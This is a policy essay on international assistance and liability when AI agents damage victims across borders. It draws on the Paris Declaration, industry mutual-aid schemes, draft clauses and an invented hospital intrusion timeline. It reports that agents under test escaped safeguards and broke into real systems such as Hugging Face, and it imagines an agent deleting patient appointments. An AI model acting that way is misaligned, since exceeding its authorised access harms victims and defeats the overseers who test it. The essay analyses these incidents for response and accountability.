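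The 1972 Liability Convention sets a stricter rule for space. A launching state must pay for damage that a space object causes on the ground, even if nobody was careless and a private company owned the object. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million for the search and clean-up, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981. A similar treaty for AI would let Chile claim against Canada without proving fault, and it would give Canada good reason to require its developers to buy insurance. The countries with the largest developers would have the most to pay, so they are unlikely to propose it.

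### Why an offer of help can look like an admission

The Soviet Union paid without admitting liability, and companies want to be able to do the same. If a developer tells a victim that its agent caused the damage, an American court would usually let the victim use that statement as evidence against the developer. Liability insurance policies also commonly require customers to get the insurer's consent before admitting fault or offering payment. A developer's lawyers may therefore want to wait until the facts are certain before telling the victim. OpenAI gave a similar reason for its delay in the Medicare case, but the published record does not show whether fear of liability played a part.

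American evidence rules give some protection. A claimant cannot use an offer to pay medical expenses to prove liability, but this rule does not cover an offer to rebuild a server or an admission made in the same conversation. The rules protect settlement offers only once there is a disputed claim, and there rarely is one on the first night. The Compensation Act 2006 goes further in England and Wales, where an apology or an offer of redress does not by itself amount to an admission of negligence. The British testing firm could rely on the Act in an English court, but a Chilean court would apply its own rules.

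The hospital and the developer can reduce the risk by agreeing in writing, before the work starts, that neither giving nor accepting help admits fault or waives a claim. The developer needs the protection on fault, and without the protection on claims the hospital could lose its right to compensation by accepting a few hours of an engineer's help. The agreement should not prevent a court from seeing the logs, because a company could then keep its most damaging records out of a lawsuit by sharing them as assistance.

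## Writing an assistance agreement: what to make binding

A victim and a developer can negotiate costs and blame during an incident, but they would lose less time if the terms were already written. The nearest existing text is the Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026, which came out of a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron.

### What the Paris signatories promised

The firmest promise is about shutdown. In the text published by Government.nl, developers commit to mechanisms that can restrict, pause or shut down models "within their control, including during training and internal use". This commitment covers unreleased models under test, such as those that broke into Hugging Face, but not downloaded copies of open-weight models. Victims also have no way to trigger the mechanism. Diario Huarpe's *Regulación de la IA* notes that the declaration names no international authority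 with the power to order a shutdown and does not specify how to halt a system spread over many servers.

The promises on information are looser. Governments, researchers and developers are "committed to" information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, but on specifics they only "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious cyber and control incidents. They also see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", and what its scope could be, so mutual assistance is still a subject for study. The declaration lists exchanges between companies and governments, between governments, and between AI companies, but none that involve a hospital.

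Governments also recognise that the law should clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. One stated aim is legal certainty for AI companies, so a government could clarify the law this way by limiting the companies' liability as easily as by extending it.

Press reports give different numbers of signatories because the list changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, names six states, ten companies and four civil society groups. The Dutch government's list of 10 November, the later of the two, has nine of each:

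- **States:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia

The additions are Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain. Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, is on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one, with no explanation on either page. OpenAI and Hugging Face, which were on opposite sides of the July intrusion, both signed.

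Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* adds that the participant list included nobody from the European Union.

### How rivals help each other in three other industries

Whether a cooperation mechanism would help is partly an empirical question, because companies in other industries already run such mechanisms.

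American electricity companies set up the Cyber Mutual Assistance programme in 2016, after a national exercise simulated attacks too large for one company to handle. Well over 100 electricity and gas companies have joined. Each signs a confidentiality agreement and names a coordinator, who can ask the other members for advice, specialists or equipment during a cyber emergency. A member may turn down any request. The companies have published little about the requests they have answered, so outsiders can't judge how well the programme works in a real attack.

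These companies had two reasons to join that AI developers lack. Most serve separate territories and seldom compete for customers, and they share a grid, so one company's failure can spread to its neighbours. They had also spent decades lending each other repair crews after storms.

The European chemical industry's emergency network, ICE, deals with transport accidents. When a tanker overturns far from the factory that filled it, the nearest people who understand the cargo may work for a competitor. The fire brigade calls a national centre, open at all hours, which finds a company that can help. Companies offer three levels of help: advice by telephone, an expert at the scene, and a crew with equipment. More than a dozen countries have such centres. The German branch, TUIS, dates from 1982 and draws on about 130 company fire brigades and specialist teams. It handles requests routinely, and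 most callers need only telephone advice, which is normally free. A company may charge for sending a crew.

Chemical companies take part because each sends tankers past its competitors' factories, and because the public blames the whole industry for a badly handled spill. The network is also the best model for AI in one important respect, because it helps public emergency services and, through them, people outside the network, whereas the American programme serves its own members.

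The technology companies created their arrangement, the Content Incident Protocol, in response to an attack in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019. A gunman killed 51 people at two mosques and streamed the attack on Facebook, which removed about 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube had founded in 2017, then wrote the protocol. When an attacker's own footage is spreading, the forum activates the protocol, alerts its members and circulates hashes, which are digital fingerprints of the files. Each company compares the hashes with uploads to its own platform and decides under its own rules what to remove.

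The forum first used the protocol after an attack in Halle, Germany, in October 2019, and again after shootings in Glendale, Arizona, in 2020 and Buffalo, New York, in 2022. After Buffalo, a copy of the attack video on Streamable, a smaller video site, still drew more than three million views before it was removed. The companies joined because governments that were preparing to regulate them put them under heavy pressure, and because taking part required little of them.

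Sharing hashes also addresses the objection that cooperation gives secrets to rivals, because a competitor that receives a hash can recognise the file but learns nothing else from it. AI developers could exchange server addresses, account names and fingerprints of stolen credentials in the same way. Such details were enough for OpenAI and Hugging Face to establish whose agents had broken in, without either having to show the other its models. Full logs contain secrets, but they need to go to the victim and its response team, not to a competing laboratory.

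### The case for keeping help voluntary

All three arrangements are voluntary, which has advantages. A company can start helping at once, whereas one under a legal duty may first ask its lawyers whether the duty applies. Engineers also tend to speak more freely when nothing they say can start an enforcement case, and on the first night of an incident, a guess from someone who knows the model may be more useful than a verified statement three days later.

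Voluntary terms also allow for national differences. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the Paris meeting that states could take different approaches to overseeing models. Japan, Britain and France all signed the Paris text, though none had joined a call for binding measures seven weeks earlier. The obvious explanation is that the softer wording won them over, though their signatures don't prove it.

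A voluntary scheme works best when the helper did nothing wrong. A chemical company that sends a crew to a competitor's spill improves its reputation, but a developer whose own agent damaged a hospital has the most to fear from helping. Even if the agreement includes a clause that helping is not an admission of fault, the logs could still be used to prove the developer was at fault.

Free-riding is the other weakness. Mengesha describes readiness for AI crises as a public good, which benefits many people but depends on a few to fund standby staff or slow down their own work. Each company does better if the others do this instead. Electricity companies can overcome this problem because the one that lends staff this year may need to borrow staff next year, but a developer in Canada that helps a hospital in Chile has no comparable reason to expect help in return.

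### The case for binding duties

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures for advanced AI. According to the Jakarta Post, they included European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and the leaders of Australia, Canada, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Kenya, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa and Spain. They cited agents that had escaped test safeguards and entered real systems, including Hugging Face's. They wanted mandatory testing and independent evaluation, and asked UN members to consider an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene countries when models cross capability thresholds. The United States, China and India were absent, as were the three later Paris signatories named above.

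The leaders' reported demands concern prevention and oversight, and none would oblige anyone to help a victim, but their reasoning also applies to assistance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all signed voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and all three later disclosed that their models had reached real organisations without authorisation during tests. If breaking a promise to help has no consequences, a company's engineers have little to point to when its lawyers advise silence.

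CeSIA, a French AI safety group, similarly complained that the Paris declaration lacks enforcement power. Stanciuc notes that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk. An enforceable commitment to assist would need a deadline, a named recipient and a consequence for breaking it. The declaration has none of these, so nobody could show that a signatory had broken its promise to share information.

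Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* makes the most specific proposal. National AI institutes, including China's, would form a rapid response network with a binding duty to exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours. Governments would also sign notification agreements with a minimum duty to respond, set low enough for every signatory to meet. The proposal follows a case in which xAI's chatbot produced sexualised images of real people. Malaysia and Indonesia banned the chatbot, Britain opened an investigation, French authorities raided X's offices, and California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop. Each acted within its own territory, and xAI restricted the images only where they were illegal.

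The Grok case gives the proposal only limited support, because regulators already knew about the images from the news, and faster data exchange would not have made them illegal in more countries. The minimum duty also extends only to what each government can do under its domestic law, so a government with no power over developers could meet it just by replying to the request. The proposal suits break-ins better, because information is usually what's missing. Even then, a response within 48 hours is fast enough to deliver evidence but far too slow to stop an agent.

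A few countries can adopt binding terms before the rest do. Canada, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands backed both the September call and the Paris Declaration. If Canada and Finland alone passed matching laws, those laws would cover the developer and the cloud company in the invented Chilean case.

### Terms drafted now for use in a crisis

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) recommend having treaties and smaller agreements ready to sign, because they expect little agreement until a crisis makes inaction too damaging. Their example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of powerful greenhouse gases. The United States led the drafting years before governments were willing to adopt it. The nuclear assistance treaty fits the same pattern, since the IAEA published guidelines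 on emergency assistance in 1984, two years before Chernobyl.

Chatham House sets three conditions for an assistance agreement. States must settle its core in advance, including its scope, main obligations and how they will handle compliance. The rest should be modular, so governments can choose the parts that suit the crisis. The agreement should also rely on existing enforcement bodies. Governments can work on a draft while they postpone arguments about money and sovereignty, because approving the text does not bind them until it enters into force.

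That last advantage is also a weakness, because the parties must settle the postponed arguments when they have the least time. A dormant agreement also doesn't cover incidents too small to count as a crisis, and the Medicare breach would probably not have triggered one. Easy and urgent duties, such as notifying a victim and preserving logs, should therefore apply at all times. The dormant part could be kept for more demanding measures, such as sending government specialists abroad or giving foreign responders a restricted model. Chatham House suggests that the network of AI institutes host rapid-response teams, starting among allies that already share intelligence.

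Mengesha proposes a lighter arrangement, in which organisations share their plans before making promises to each other. A public authority would keep a "Scenario Response Registry" with a library of possible incidents. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file what would make them act, what they would do and which resources they would commit. The authority would check the filings for gaps and contradictions. In the Chilean case, the Finnish cloud company might file that it suspends a machine only after its customer has answered, and the British testing firm might file that it answers on working days. Anyone comparing the two filings would see in advance that the machine could keep running all weekend.

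Experiments on climate cooperation support the idea. In the games that Mengesha cites, players had to invest jointly to avoid a disaster. When they did not know the danger threshold, investment collapsed, even among players who preferred to cooperate. Mengesha argues that visible plans would, possibly without any legal commitment, make each party more confident that the others will act.

To discourage empty filings, companies would also post bonds and forfeit them if they failed to act when their own triggers were met. This would partly address free-riding, since inaction would cost money. But a company that chooses its own trigger can protect its bond by choosing a vague or very high one, so the independent panel that Mengesha wants to oversee the scenarios would have to set a minimum trigger for each type of organisation. Because an attacker would gain from knowing how each company responds,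 Mengesha would restrict access to the filings while keeping the scenario library open.

### An agreement without the United States and China

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that the United States or China will accept enforceable terms at present. They argue that the United States can regulate its own industry if it wants to and gains nothing by binding itself abroad, while China cannot accept outside access to model parameters and training processes. This objection is stronger against a treaty that limits what developers may build than against one about assistance, because a developer can warn a hospital, preserve a log and stop an agent without showing anyone its parameters.

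American companies can also sign without their government, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did in Paris. If they signed a contract instead of a declaration, a court could enforce it. English law allows a contract to give rights to outsiders identified only as members of a class, such as "any organisation whose systems a signatory's agent has entered". The hospital could then sue under the agreement even though it had not seen it before that night.

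The United States does join agreements that it leads. On 15 November, six days after the Paris meeting, it and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains and infrastructure, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Britain and Japan signed both texts. The partners agreed to set up working groups, including one on security that could take up emergency contact points without reopening the dispute over regulation. Libnanews reports that Britain also plans to make AI a leading priority of its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China.

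These routes would leave large gaps. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers would owe nothing under a contract they had not signed. Governments could require companies to sign before selling AI services to public bodies, but a small country has little to offer a company that does not want its business.

### Seven clauses

An assistance agreement needs both a contract between developers, evaluators and cloud companies and matching national laws, so that a company cannot avoid the duties by not signing. The case for making each clause binding is different.

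| Clause | For a duty | For discretion | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the victim | It costs little, and the victim cannot act without it | Early reports may be wrong, and false alarms waste staff time | The regulator of whoever runs the agent; the victim, under the contract |
| Preserve logs | Nobody can recover deleted records, and copying is cheap | Companies keep personal data for longer | Courts and police, by order; a regulator, by fines |
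| Stop the system | Damage grows by the hour, and often only the operator or host can act | A false report could shut down an innocent customer | The authority where the machine stands; the cloud company, under its customer contract |
| Reply within a set time | A quick refusal lets the victim ask elsewhere | Small firms may have no night staff | A secretariat that publishes response times; the contract's penalties |
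| Give model access | The best investigative tools may be restricted ones | An impostor could misuse the model, and export rules may forbid access | Hardly anyone on the night; a regulator could review refusals later |
| Lend staff | The developer's engineers know things that nobody else does | Staff are scarce, and travel can be dangerous | The victim, for help by telephone; nobody, realistically, for travel |
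| Pay | The developer gains a reason to watch its agents | Fault may be shared, and unlimited bills would deter companies from joining | Courts or arbitrators; an insurer or deposit can guarantee the money |

The first four clauses should be binding because they are urgent, take few resources to carry out and are easy to check. Model access should stay voluntary. For staff and payment, the agreement should set a narrow duty and leave anything beyond it to the parties' discretion. The draft below follows this division, and its time limits are untested proposals.

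1. **Notify.** Whoever runs the agent telephones the victim within one hour of finding good evidence of an intrusion. If nobody answers within 30 minutes, the caller tries the next contact.
2. **Preserve.** Every party that learns of the incident keeps its records for 180 days.
3. **Stop.** The operator or host suspends the agent within one hour of a credible report from a national CSIRT, and copies the disk first if time allows.
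4. **Reply.** Every party answers a request for help within four hours and gives reasons for any refusal.
5. **Model access.** The provider decides, within the same four hours.
6. **Staff.** The developer and the operator each put an engineer on the telephone within six hours of learning of the incident. Any further staff are voluntary.
7. **Pay.** Whoever ran the agent pays the victim's reasonable recovery costs up to an agreed limit, and can recover a share from others at fault. Helpers who had no part in the incident get their costs back.

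The third clause carries the greatest risk of abuse, because someone could fake a report to take a competitor offline. Requiring the report to come through a CSIRT makes that harder. A host that suspends a machine in good faith should not have to compensate its customer, provided it restores the service once the mistake is clear.

The limit in the seventh clause makes the risk insurable, and a small testing firm could not join without that limit. A victim with larger losses could still sue for the rest. The agreement would also let parties use shared logs only for the response and for legal claims, so a hospital could not pass a developer's secrets to the developer's rivals.

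To discourage free-riding, the agreement could let members request staff and tools from each other only if they keep a working contact point. That condition should not apply to victims. A hospital that has never heard of the agreement would still be owed the warning, the logs and the shutdown.

### One night in four countries

The invented Chilean case shows what these clauses would change. In this version, the agent keeps working after Friday night. It deletes 30 appointments an hour. Every duration below is an assumption, chosen to be plausible. The month is December, when Santiago is three hours behind London, five behind Helsinki and two ahead of Toronto. Times are in Santiago time, with the hours since the break-in in brackets.

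Under present rules:

- **Friday 23.10 (0):** The agent breaks in from a rented machine in Finland.
- **Saturday 02.10 (3):** A technician notices missing appointments.
- **03.10 (4):** The hospital confirms a break-in and blocks the Finnish address. The agent switches to another address at the same cloud company.
- **04.10 (5):** The hospital emails the company's complaints inbox.
- **13.10 (14):** An employee in Helsinki reads the email and asks for proof.
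- **19.10 (20):** The company suspends the machine but does not name its customer. The agent has deleted 600 appointments.
- **Monday 06.00 (55):** Staff at the British testing firm arrive at work and read the log.
- **11.00 (60):** The Canadian developer learns of the break-in from the firm.
- **Wednesday 11.00 (108):** After two days of legal review, the firm tells the hospital that an AI agent was responsible.
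- **The next Monday, 11.00 (228):** The hospital receives a full list of the accounts and records involved.

If all the companies had signed the contract and Chile had a contact point that answered at night, the first four hours would be the same.

- **Saturday 03.40 (4½):** Chile's CSIRT has checked the hospital's report and calls the cloud company's duty number.
- **04.40 (5½):** The company copies the disk and suspends the machine. The agent has deleted 165 appointments.
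- **05.10 (6):** The company reaches the testing firm's duty engineer in Britain.
- **06.10 (7):** The engineer has read enough of the log to identify the agent.
- **06.40 (7½):** The engineer tells the hospital what happened and which records to check before its Saturday patients arrive.
- **07.10 (8):** The developer's duty officer answers the telephone in Toronto.
- **13.10 (14):** One of the developer's engineers joins the call, at the end of the six hours allowed.
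- **Monday 23.10 (72):** The hospital receives the full list.

On these assumptions, the agent stops 14½ hours sooner and deletes 435 fewer appointments. The hospital learns about the AI agent four days earlier and has the full list six and a half days earlier.

The clauses do not shorten the first four hours, which make up most of the remaining 5½. The hospital still had to notice the damage and rule out a fault in its own software. The duty to notify had no effect on when the agent stopped, because it begins only when a party knows about the incident, and nobody at the testing firm was watching. If the hospital had noticed nothing either, the agent could have run until the firm opened on Monday and deleted 1,650 appointments without anyone breaching the agreement.

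Live monitoring would save more time than the seven clauses together. If an alarm had reached the firm's engineer within 30 minutes and the engineer had stopped the agent 30 minutes later, the agent would have deleted 30 appointments. Developers could require live monitoring in their testing contracts now by forbidding evaluators to leave an agent unattended when it can attack networks.

A deadline also can't eliminate the time needed to search the logs. In the second timeline, the hospital gets the full list more than 64 hours after the engineer's first call, and it may find more damage while it restores its records. The payment clause would settle who owes the money, but the parties could still argue for months about which costs were reasonable.

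The result depends heavily on who has signed. If the testing firm had not, the machine would still stop after 5½ hours, but the hospital might wait until the following week for an explanation. If the cloud company had not, the hospital would again have to rely on the complaints inbox. The developer's signature would matter less that night, because the testing firm controlled the agent, but without it nobody could search the developer's records for other victims.

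The gain also depends on how slow we assume the present system is. Some large cloud companies already have staff who handle attack reports at night. If the Finnish company were one of them and suspended the machine within an hour of the hospital's email, the agent would stop after six hours under present rules, and the stop clause would save only 30 minutes. The hospital would still have to wait until Wednesday to learn that the intruder was an AI agent.
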